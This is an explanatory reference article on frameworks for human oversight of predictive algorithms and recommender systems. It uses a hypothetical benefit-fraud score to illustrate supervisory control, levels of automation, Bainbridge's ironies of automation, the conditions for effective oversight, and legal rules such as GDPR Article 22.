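# Human oversight of predictive algorithms and recommender systems: the main frameworks and what they assume

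## Predictions, recommendations and what it means to oversee them

Human oversight of algorithms means assigning people to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Governments, courts and firms rely on it for two common kinds of system. A predictive algorithm turns data about a case into a score, a class or a forecast that someone may act on, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or a benefit claim is false. A recommender system selects and orders items for a user, such as videos or products, and learns from how the user responds.

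Definitions of oversight differ in breadth. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as involving at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly as a deliberate activity, often spread over several people and organisations, that is judged by whether harms become rarer and milder. An overseer is anyone assigned to monitor a system and intervene in it. A reviewer has the narrower job of output review, which means checking a single output and accepting, changing or rejecting it. A reviewer who departs from the output overrides it.

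### From a claim to a fraud flag

A hypothetical benefit agency that wants to find false claims would typically start by collecting past claims that investigators have settled. It would then clean the records and fit a model to them. The model is a formula that weights each recorded fact by how strongly it was associated with fraud. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission in 2020, describes the same sequence for organisations of every kind. Developers prepare the data, train and compare models to find the most appropriate one, and build its probability scores into applications that make decisions or trigger actions.

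Suppose the agency's formula uses three facts, each worth 1 if true of the claimant and 0 if not:

*z* = −4 + 1.5 × (declared income differs from tax record) + 1.0 × (two changes of address in a year) + 2.4 × (bank account shared with another claimant)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The second line converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. For a woman whose record shows all three facts, *z* is 0.9 and the score is 0.71. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies, about 71 of every 100 claimants with her score have made a false claim and 29 have not. If a clerk had mistakenly entered her one move twice, correcting the record would lower *z* to −0.1 and the score to 0.48.

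A score has no consequence until someone attaches one to it, usually by way of a threshold. Say the agency handles 3,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and considers two places to draw the line:

| Threshold | Claims flagged | False claims caught | Honest claimants flagged | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 71 | 29 | 129 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 128 | 92 | 72 |

Lowering the threshold catches 57 more false claims but puts 63 more honest people under suspicion. Crootof, Kaminski and Price note in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a classifier that catches more true cases will typically raise more false alarms too. The data cannot determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on how bad the agency thinks it is to investigate an honest claimant compared with paying a dishonest one.

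At a threshold of 0.7, the woman's file goes to an official with the clerk's mistake still in it. Nobody would have reviewed it if the record had been correct. The official may ask her for bank statements, open an investigation or stop her payments.

### From a catalogue to a feed

A recommender system works faster, and no official makes the final decision. When someone opens a video app, for example, the service has millions of videos to choose from, too many to assess one by one in a fraction of a second. A quick, crude filter therefore first selects a few hundred candidates, such as new uploads from channels the person follows, videos watched by people with similar histories, and videos that are popular nearby. A slower model then estimates how the person would respond to each candidate, and the app ranks the candidates by those estimates.

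The definition of a good response is a choice, much like the threshold. Suppose the service ranks items by the chance of a click multiplied by the expected minutes of viewing after that click. A documentary with a 10% chance of a click and 12 expected minutes scores 1.2. A clip with a 30% chance and 3 expected minutes scores 0.9, so the documentary ranks first. If the service ranked by clicks alone, the clip would rank first.

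The person plays the documentary to the end. The service logs that, along with everything the person scrolled past, and uses the log to update the model, so tomorrow's candidates and their order will be slightly different. The model gets no data on how the person would have responded to videos the app never displayed, which is one way such systems' own choices shape what they learn. Whoever chose minutes watched rather than clicks as the model's target influenced the evening's viewing more than anyone could have by inspecting a single recommendation.

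### In, on and over the loop

Most discussions of oversight classify arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace this vague picture with a causal question: would the decision have been issued without the person?

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. The 0.71 goes into an investigator's queue, and payments to the claimant continue until the investigator signs a suspension. Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. An investigator whose signature is required is a gate even if they sign everything. Baum and Laux's own example is a judge who receives a risk score and must still decide on parole or a sentence.

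In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, the software suspends payments to everyone above 0.7 at the end of the day unless an investigator watching the list cancels a suspension first. If the investigator is off sick, the claimant loses her benefit, whereas she would keep it if suspensions needed the investigator's approval, even though the two designs may look alike on the investigator's screen. Older scales of automation put approval and veto at adjacent levels, and Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes there in kind, not only in degree.

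In a human-over-the-loop arrangement, people set the system's objectives and limits and check its aggregate results. A committee sets the threshold at 0.7, bars the model from using nationality, and limits the software to 100 suspensions a month. Every quarter the committee checks how many suspensions were overturned on appeal, and in which districts. Nobody at the agency opens the woman's file. PDPC gives a real example. Suade, a firm that sells regulatory software to financial institutions, had tuned its model to raise more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cases. It learned from user research that some clients wanted the reverse, and it kept people in charge of that setting.

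Usage varies, particularly for the last of these terms. PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, and *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists "human in command" as the third traditional model. Baum and Laux classify periodic audits as the slow form of on-the-loop oversight and limits set in advance as its anticipatory form. They also point out that both forms act on the process and cannot change the individual decision. For example, an audit in March does not restore payments that a claimant lost in January unless someone also reopens her case.

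Another option is to let the algorithm run without human intervention. PDPC would allow this for an online shop's food recommendations because a bad suggestion does little harm and the customer decides whether to buy. The ride-hailing company Grab chose the same approach for matching drivers to passengers, partly because it makes more than 5,000 matches a minute.

Baum and Laux deny that being in the loop guarantees anything. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is in the loop but, on their account, oversees nothing, while a well-prepared person on the loop may protect the claimant better. PDPC comes close to treating these arrangements as a scale from strong control to weak when it describes the person in the loop as retaining full control. Baum and Laux's view is more convincing, because a person's place in the process determines only what happens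 by default.

### What oversight is for

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why a regulator might want a person in the loop, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Three of these matter most when a system scores people.

One purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. The system may have a fact wrong, such as a duplicated address. Its answer may be right for most people but wrong in this person's circumstances, or statistically accurate but the product of a bias that society rejects. Crootof and colleagues count all of these as errors a human might correct. Their example is Michigan's MIDAS, which flagged people for unemployment fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings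 were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, though the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, and 44% is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud.

Another purpose is to give each person individual consideration. Crootof and colleagues describe a dignitary role, which protects the dignity of the person affected by the decision. The claimant may want a person to hear her account before the agency cuts off her income, even if the score is correct. This purpose can conflict with accuracy. A regulator may reasonably require a human decision without expecting better results, and an official who treats every case as special gives up the consistency that made the formula attractive.

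The remaining purpose is to keep someone responsible. A named official who signed the suspension can explain it to a court and take the blame if it was unlawful. That official is often also the last person able to stop a mistake. But people can be blamed for mistakes they were poorly placed to stop. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two fatal crashes of its 737 Max, but investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and too little information about it in pilots' training materials. The EDPS warns that adding a human to automated decisions can similarly become a way to deflect accountability for what the system does.

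Each purpose of oversight needs its own test. Oversight corrects errors if decisions are wrong less often with the reviewer than without. It provides individual consideration if somebody read the file and was free to decide differently. It secures responsibility if the person who answers for the decision had the knowledge and power to change it. An investigator may study every file carefully and still make more mistakes than the formula would have made alone, which meets the second test but fails the first. Much of the argument about whether oversight "works" comes from people having different tests in mind.

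### What output review takes for granted

For predictive algorithms, the usual answer to all three demands has been to review outputs. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), oversight of conventional systems focused on a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, and mainly on ensuring that it was correct. The literature review in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) covers research on both predictive algorithms and recommender systems. It finds that researchers dispute what else oversight should include but agree that spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part. Dhanorkar and colleagues also argue that governance frameworks assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

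Output review can control a system only if five things are true:

1. There is a distinct output to look at.
2. Someone can look at it before it takes effect.
3. The reviewer can tell when it is wrong.
4. The reviewer has the authority, time and will to change it.
5. Checking single cases adds up to control of the whole system.

This list is this reference's own analysis. It overlaps with a longer list of assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed, including that operators have the authority to decide, the ability to do the task, the tools to override the system and the right intentions.

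The fraud score fits the idea of a distinct output well because it is a single number attached to one name and one date. A feed is harder to divide into distinct outputs. A reviewer could examine a single video, the order of twenty videos or a month of viewing, and a feed that is harmless at one of these scales can be harmful at another. The idea fits software agents even less well, because they carry out many steps on a user's behalf.

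The timing of oversight depends on how the system is designed. EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The agency can hold a suspension for a week while someone reads the file, but a video app's recommendation takes effect as soon as it appears on the screen. Even scores may take effect before anyone reviews them. If a system picks out people for the police to stop and search, a human assessment that clears them afterwards comes too late to spare them the search.

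It is hard to tell when a score is wrong. Of 100 people who score 0.71, 29 are honest, but the model has not malfunctioned in their cases, because 0.71 is the probability that the three facts support. To find those 29, a reviewer needs information the formula lacked, perhaps from a phone call that reveals the clerk's mistake. A reviewer who sees only the score and the same three facts has little basis for identifying them. For a recommendation, it is often unclear what "wrong" would mean.

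An overseer may lack authority, time or will even when the other two are present. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override it, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients by matching income records, staff could question a notice but worked under targets that rewarded volume. The invented agency would face the same time pressure. Lowering its threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 would raise the reviewers' load from 50 hours to 110, at half an hour a file.

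Good decisions on single files also do not necessarily make for a well-controlled system. If investigators read only flagged claims, then at the higher threshold they never see the 129 false claims that the model missed. They may clear all 29 honest claimants without noticing that 15 of them live in the same district, because no single file shows this. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and may redesign or retrain the system. Recommender systems can produce harms that exist only in the aggregate. PDPC gives the example of a popular algorithm for recommending stocks. Each piece of advice might be sound, but if enough investors follow it at the same time, the market becomes more volatile for everyone.

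## The overseer as supervisor: human-in-the-loop frameworks

The oldest way to deal with a fallible machine is to put a competent person in charge of it. If someone watches the machine and can override it, together they should be safer than the machine alone. Engineers developed this idea for submersibles, aircraft and power stations long before anyone used algorithms to score benefit claimants.

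In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a report on undersea robots that an operator controls from a distance. Sound signals travel slowly through water, so an operator who steered every movement would always be reacting to where the robot had been. It made more sense to give the robot a goal, let it handle the details and step in when something went wrong. Sheridan called this supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who directs staff, and he divided the supervisor's work into five roles. For the fraud score at the invented benefit agency, they would look like this:

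- Plan: decide what the system is for, and how many honest claimants the agency is willing to investigate for each false claim it catches.
- Instruct: turn the plan into settings, such as the facts in the formula and the threshold of 0.7.
- Monitor: watch what the system does and look for signs of failure.
- Intervene: cancel a suspension, change a setting or switch the software off.
- Learn: use what happened to plan better next time.

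The best argument for having a supervisor is that people and machines fail in different ways. The formula applies the same weights to the last claim of the day as to the first, but it cannot account for a flood that has forced half a town to change address twice in a year, which anyone who follows the news would know about. The supervisor does not have to score claims better than the formula, only to recognise when the formula cannot handle a case and make sure that the same failure does not happen twice.

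A reviewer at the agency has a much smaller job than Sheridan's supervisor. Managers do the planning and data scientists write the instructions, so the reviewer only monitors and intervenes, one file at a time. If the flood produces two hundred mistaken flags, a supervisor can change the formula, but a reviewer has to clear each file individually. Recent work often starts from this smaller job. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, treat monitoring and intervention as the two fundamental processes of oversight.

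### How much to hand over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to decide which parts of a job to automate, and how far. They start from the observation that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. They then split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's report. The wording of the scale fits the choice of action best:

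| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
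| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Software may collect the defendant's age, convictions and missed court dates from official databases, in which case acquisition is highly automated. A formula turns those facts into a score with no human input, so analysis is fully automated. The judge chooses between release and detention. If the judge sees only the score, that choice is at level 1, because the computer has proposed nothing. If the software also recommends "release with weekly reporting", the choice is at level 4. Action is at level 1 either way, since the judge signs the order and jail staff carry it out.

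A county could move the decision up the scale without changing the formula. If jail staff release everyone below a cut-off unless a judge objects by noon, the decision is at level 6. The scheme also shows that the phrase "a human makes the final decision" covers little of the process, because a judge can have the last word on release without helping to choose which facts count or how much weight each one gets.

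Parasuraman and his co-authors propose that designers choose between levels of automation by first considering how each would affect a person's mental workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it would lead to complacency or loss of skill. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Some researchers doubt that such scales describe real work. In a reply to David Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the results probably depend on more than how people process information. This seems right for courts. How a judge uses a score may depend on factors that a ten-point scale leaves out, such as the length of the day's list or fear of a headline about a released defendant.

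### Bainbridge's argument

Supervisory control needs a supervisor who is still good at the job after years of watching a machine do it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation undermines exactly this. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

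1. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The leftovers are an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. The first monitors could draw on what they learned under manual control, but the next generation will never have learned it.
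3. Taking over also requires a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has had no chance to do so.
4. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the situation calls for more skill than average, not less.
5. Monitoring is no easier. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.
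6. The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. The operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to assess them.

Bainbridge called this last assignment an impossible task. She summed up the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a job that only someone still controlling the process by hand could do. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the most investment in training operators.

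Some of these steps apply better than others to risk scores. An investigator who has a week to read a file can build up a picture of the case, so the point about sudden takeovers mostly doesn't apply. The vigilance experiments don't matter much either, because errors at the agency aren't rare enough. At the higher threshold, 29 of every 100 flags point to an honest person. Loss of skill is a more serious worry. An official who reads only flagged files for five years gets no practice at finding fraud in an unsorted pile, and may forget what an ordinary claim looks like.

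The last step of Bainbridge's argument is the most damaging to output review, but it holds only if the person and the computer have the same information. An investigator, however, can phone the claimant to learn more. The argument therefore rules out a reviewer who only rechecks the computer's calculation using the same inputs, but not one who gathers new information.

### Redesigning the supervisor's job

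Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them, so she proposed ways to make their job possible. Where an unlikely event needs a quick response, operators should have alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if a less transparent method would be more efficient. Operators should control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable,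 she thought they should not build the process.

The agency could easily copy the hands-on period by giving each investigator ten unscored files every Monday. This would maintain their skills and give the agency some cases for comparing investigators with the formula.

Other remedies are less promising. One proposal was to keep operators alert by making more happen on their screens, but Bainbridge warned that adding artificial computer failures would destroy their trust in the system. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their judgment where the instructions fall short.

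*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this last point to all the profession's methods. The essay argues that training, procedures, design and automation all treat variation in how people work as a problem to eliminate or control, although few of these remedies would work without it. For example, a manual that lists valid grounds for overriding a fraud flag protects the people in the flooded town only if some official is willing to act on a ground that nobody thought to list.

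A more technical proposal is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine during the work. For example, it might return some work to an operator who has too little to do. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the origins of adaptive automation and discusses the problem of classifying the operator's state, which the system must do before it can decide when to move tasks. A file-review office probably has little use for such a system, since it can plan its Monday files in advance.

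Almost thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the ironies it described in case studies from three domains and found that they persisted. Gaube's group describes the loss of skill as a central dilemma for AI too, and cites research on endoscopists who had grown used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. They want organisations to invest in maintaining overseers' expertise, which reduces the savings that justified the automation.

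### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Bainbridge described how a supervisor's job goes wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues examined what makes oversight effective. The European Union was then about to adopt its AI Act, Article 14 of which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

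The conditions can be tested against the case of the woman whose fraud score reached 0.71 because a clerk entered her move twice. Four different reviewers could fail to help her, each because the reviewer lacks a single condition.

Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a reviewer spots the duplicate entry and clicks "reject", but the payment software doesn't process rejections and stops the money overnight anyway. The reviewer understands the case, is alert and wants to help, but lacks causal power because the button has no effect. Sterz and her co-authors call such a button a pseudo-option.

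Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. A second official has a working button, but the screen shows only the score and a tick beside "two changes of address". Nothing on it suggests that the tick could be a clerical error, so the official approves the suspension in good faith. On this account, the overseer needs enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the job, but not perfect knowledge.

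Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow through. An overseer lacks it if she has found the mistake and decided to reject the suspension, but has barely slept for two nights and signs the approval in a daze. Sterz and her co-authors would also say self-control is lacking when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. An exhausted or bored overseer will often lose epistemic access as well, so it is hard to construct an example in which only self-control is missing.

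Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which includes giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected. An investigator may be alert, see the mistake and have the power to correct it, yet approve the suspension because the office has a monthly target or because every rejection requires a written report. A worse case is an overseer who uses the position to cause harm. The paper's example is a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour.

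Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. The investigator who signs to meet the target is responsible for the woman's lost income, but the colleague with the dead button, the one with the uninformative screen and the one who has not slept are not, at least in the moment. An employer who wants a named official to answer for each decision therefore has to supply the first three conditions, or it will be blaming someone who isn't morally responsible.

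The definition's weak point is the word "sufficient", on which both causal power and epistemic access depend. Sterz and her co-authors leave it vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of control, and they do not try to settle how much is enough. But for a fraud score, how much is enough is the main question. If no reviewer can pick out most of the 29 honest people among 100 flagged claimants, the definition implies that nobody at the agency has epistemic access. That conclusion is useful, but the agency needs an experiment to reach it, because the definition alone cannot establish whether any actual reviewer passes.

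The paper offers a checklist of sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, grouped into the design of the system, the person and the surroundings. Training is the only factor expected to help with all four conditions. Time pressure mainly hurts causal power and epistemic access. Accountability can help or hinder, since someone who must justify every override may pay closer attention or may stop overriding. The paper acknowledges that much of this matching of factors to conditions still needs empirical research.

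Two items on the checklist, independent thinking and preselection, apply directly to scores. A judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that agree with it, so a court might protect independent thinking by withholding the score until the judge has formed a view. This would also matter for a bare score at level 1 of the automation scale, which can steer the decision without recommending anything. In preselection, a tool clears the obviously sound outputs and passes only the rest to a person. This saves attention, but it again raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm stops working.

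### Making oversight a job worth doing

It is easier to give overseers a working button for intervening than to keep them engaged through hundreds of files. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) approach this difficulty as a problem of work design, meaning the content and organisation of a person's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. They draw on the SMART model, which holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery, gives autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands.

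They ran four workshops with a total of twelve people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology. Each participant received 82 student answers that an AI model had already graded and had 20 minutes to oversee the grading. The researchers explained that university rules required a human overseer and asked participants to consider how they would approach such a job in future.

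Most of them began by regrading the answers and comparing their marks with the AI's. With under 15 seconds per answer, they could not finish, and they found the attempt inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old grading habits. Like Ephrath's operators, they were doing the original job and checking the computer as well. After reflection, they preferred to look at a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. One participant who looked for students at risk of failing unfairly had a better experience than the others, because the work seemed to matter.

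From these sessions and the SMART model, Faas and colleagues derived twelve considerations for designing oversight software. Overseers should be able to choose which cases to examine and see how their corrections affect the overall results. The software could put borderline cases in a separate area, display the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise and let overseers share odd cases with one another. Some suggestions involve trade-offs. For example, participants liked the idea of consulting an AI with a human-like character as a colleague, but the researchers warn that this could increase bias.

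One of their suggestions is to give the interface a "change grading" button but no "accept" button, so that nobody feels obliged to regrade every test. A grade would then stand unless someone changed it. This would change the oversight from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop, which may well be a better use of the 20 minutes, but a law or exam regulation that requires a human decision on each case would not allow it.

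The study is small, all the participants were between 20 and 32, and the analysis covers what they did, felt and wanted, not how many grading errors they caught. It gives good reason to think that people drift into redoing the machine's work, but whether better job design makes them catch more of its mistakes remains to be tested.

### From one overseer to several layers

Sterz and her co-authors define effectiveness for one overseer at a time, while Gaube's group asks how an organisation should arrange several. The group's framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It separates a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people manage the risks of that work. Each layer usually has a task, people, technology and a surrounding organisation, but the oversight layer can do without technology and some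 task layers run without people.

Their radiology example concerns software that checks head CT scans for bleeding. In the task layer, the software highlights suspicious areas, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves suspected cases up the worklist. A radiologist reads the scan and signs the report, following the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer exists to catch errors such as missed bleeds and to fix problems in how the hospital uses the software.

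If the software marks a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed, real-time oversight falls to the radiologist reading the scan. She compares the mark with the image, earlier scans and the patient's symptoms, considers what would happen if she acted on it, decides the software is wrong and corrects the report. Gaube et al. describe these steps as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, which starts again once the intervention has taken effect.

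Suppose that such false alarms double in the month after the hospital changes its scanner settings. Each radiologist may see only two or three. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers are responsible for systemic oversight. They study the combined figures every week or month and can spot the increase. They may then restrict the software to certain patients, have it retrained or suspend it.

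Compliance oversight enforces the law and the hospital's contracts. Compliance officers and regulators check audits and incident reports against the software's approved use. They can order retraining or withdraw approval regardless of what the local radiologists think of the product. The layers of oversight depend on one another for information, so a radiologist who corrects every false alarm without reporting it protects her own patients but leaves the safety team with no record of the false alarms.

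The example also has a problem that more careful radiologists could not fix. If the software misses a bleed, the scan stays lower in the worklist, and the radiologist may reach it an hour later than if it had been flagged. She is in the loop for the diagnosis, but by then the order of the list has already taken effect. Someone monitoring the whole queue would have to address such delays.

Gaube's group and Sterz's differ over whether one person can hold two roles. The Dagstuhl framework allows the radiologist to be both a user of the software and its overseer, because its roles need not belong to separate people. Sterz's group warns that holding both roles can corrupt intentions. For example, a recruiter must find the best candidates and also correct unfair scores, but correcting a score may mean inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. The radiologist is under pressure to work quickly,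 since the hospital also judges her department on how fast it reports emergency scans. Hospitals can hardly hire a second radiologist for every scan, so having someone else audit a sample is a more realistic safeguard.

The Dagstuhl framework also distinguishes three goals, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when a scan never arrives at the server and the radiologist reads it unaided. Bainbridge worried about this situation because it depends on skills that the radiologist has less reason to practise when she uses the software. Error detection means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means that the person and the machine do better together than either would alone.

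Investigators can detect a score's errors without achieving synergy. Of the 100 claims flagged at the agency, 71 are false and 29 are honest, so investigators who uphold every flag are right 71 times. If they clear 20 of the honest claimants but also let off 25 of the dishonest ones, they detect 20 errors but are right only 66 times (20 + 46). If they let off only 5 dishonest claimants, they are right 86 times (20 + 66). This counts as synergy only if the same investigators would have been right fewer than 86 times without the score.

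An agency could still prefer the investigators who were right 66 times, because they spared 20 honest people an accusation, even though they missed 25 frauds. The goal it should adopt depends on how it weighs false accusations against missed frauds, as the choice of threshold did.

Gaube and her co-authors tried their template on hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery as well as radiology. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps in a plan, but the trials did not measure whether it reduces harm, which is how the group defines effective oversight.

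### Assumptions and requirements

The table shows how each framework treats the five assumptions behind output review. "Assumed" means that the framework takes the assumption for granted, and "required" means that a designer or employer is expected to make sure it holds.

| Framework | Distinct output | Chance to look in time | Can tell when it is wrong | Authority, time and will | Single checks add up |
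|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | Not needed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed |
| Stages and levels of automation | Assumed | Depends on the level | Required | Partly required | Assumed |
| Bainbridge's remedies | Not needed | Required | Required | Partly required | Not needed |
| Four conditions | Not needed | Required | Required | Required | Left open |
| Dagstuhl layers | Assumed for real-time oversight | Required | Required | Required | Rejected |

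Sheridan and Bainbridge had continuous processes in mind, so their supervisor never had to control a system through decisions on individual cases. Parasuraman and his co-authors judge a design by the operator's workload and awareness, but they assume the operator means well. Only the Dagstuhl group says explicitly that reviewing individual outputs is not enough.

The frameworks also differ on what should happen if nobody can meet a requirement. Sterz and her co-authors would call the oversight ineffective, while the Dagstuhl group lists the proper response as an open question. Bainbridge argued against building processes that fail too fast for anyone to intervene if the consequences would be intolerable.

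## Human involvement as a legal requirement

Engineers had people supervise machines because they expected the two together to do better than the machines alone. Many lawmakers also believe that some decisions are unacceptable unless a person takes part in them, however accurate the software is.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sets out the reasons supporters give for requiring human oversight. They want to protect dignity, provide individual justice and reduce errors. They also argue that people find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and that decisions that depend on ethics or context need human judgement. Finally, they want decisions to be contestable, meaning the person affected can learn of the decision, inspect the grounds for it and put her case to someone who can change it.

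These reasons call for human review at different times. Dignity and individual justice require someone to read the file before the decision is made, but a claimant can still contest a decision if a reviewer looks at it only after she complains.

Governments like laws that require both a formula and an official because this seems a good compromise between consistency and discretion. But discretion can lead to arbitrary and biased treatment, and Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

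### Forty-one policies, three kinds of rule

Green collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include laws and bills, official guidance, and manuals, policies and court rulings about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle that each one stressed most:

| Principle | Documents | Type of document | Example |
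|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 laws or bills | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 pieces of guidance, 10 documents on US risk tools | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Demand "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 pieces of guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

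The counts indicate what wording policymakers choose, but not how common each rule is worldwide. For example, ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American risk tools that Green selected because they were controversial.

Laws in the "solely automated" group also differ in strength. The GDPR and laws in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default. Those in Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow them but give protections to the people affected. Twelve of the laws and bills in this group explicitly include a right to human intervention, which lets people ask a human to review a decision after it is made. Green objects that this puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom won't know about the right or have the means to use it.

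The documents that demand "meaningful" input try to close an obvious loophole, since an organisation could hire someone to click "approve" and claim that its decisions were no longer solely automated. None of them defines the word precisely, but Green finds three elements in them:

- The reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, and has the competence and authority to override it.
- The reviewer understands how the algorithm works and how it reaches its outputs.
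- The reviewer does not depend on the algorithm, and considers all the information relevant to the decision.

At the invented agency, an investigator would meet this standard if she could cancel a suspension, knew that two changes of address add 1.0 to the total, and phoned the claimant before deciding. She could meet all three elements and still clear the wrong people, because none of them concerns her results. They also don't require her to want to protect the claimant, which Sterz and her co-authors count as a condition of effective oversight. Green concludes that such policies rest on an ability that people mostly lack, and he would move the main control from reviewers to institutions.

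### GDPR Article 22, step by step

Article 22 is the model for many of the other laws. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. A lawyer for the woman who scored 0.71 would work through it roughly like this:

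1. *Is there a decision about her?* Stopping her payments is one. Whether the score is also one is a harder question.
2. *Did automated processing alone produce it?* If the software stops all payments above 0.7, yes. If an investigator studies her file and then signs the suspension, no.
3. *Is the effect legal or similarly significant?* Losing a benefit changes what she is legally entitled to, so it qualifies. The order of videos in an app usually would not, and the EU regulates recommender systems mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act.
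4. *Does an exception apply?* An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefit agency would normally need an authorising law.
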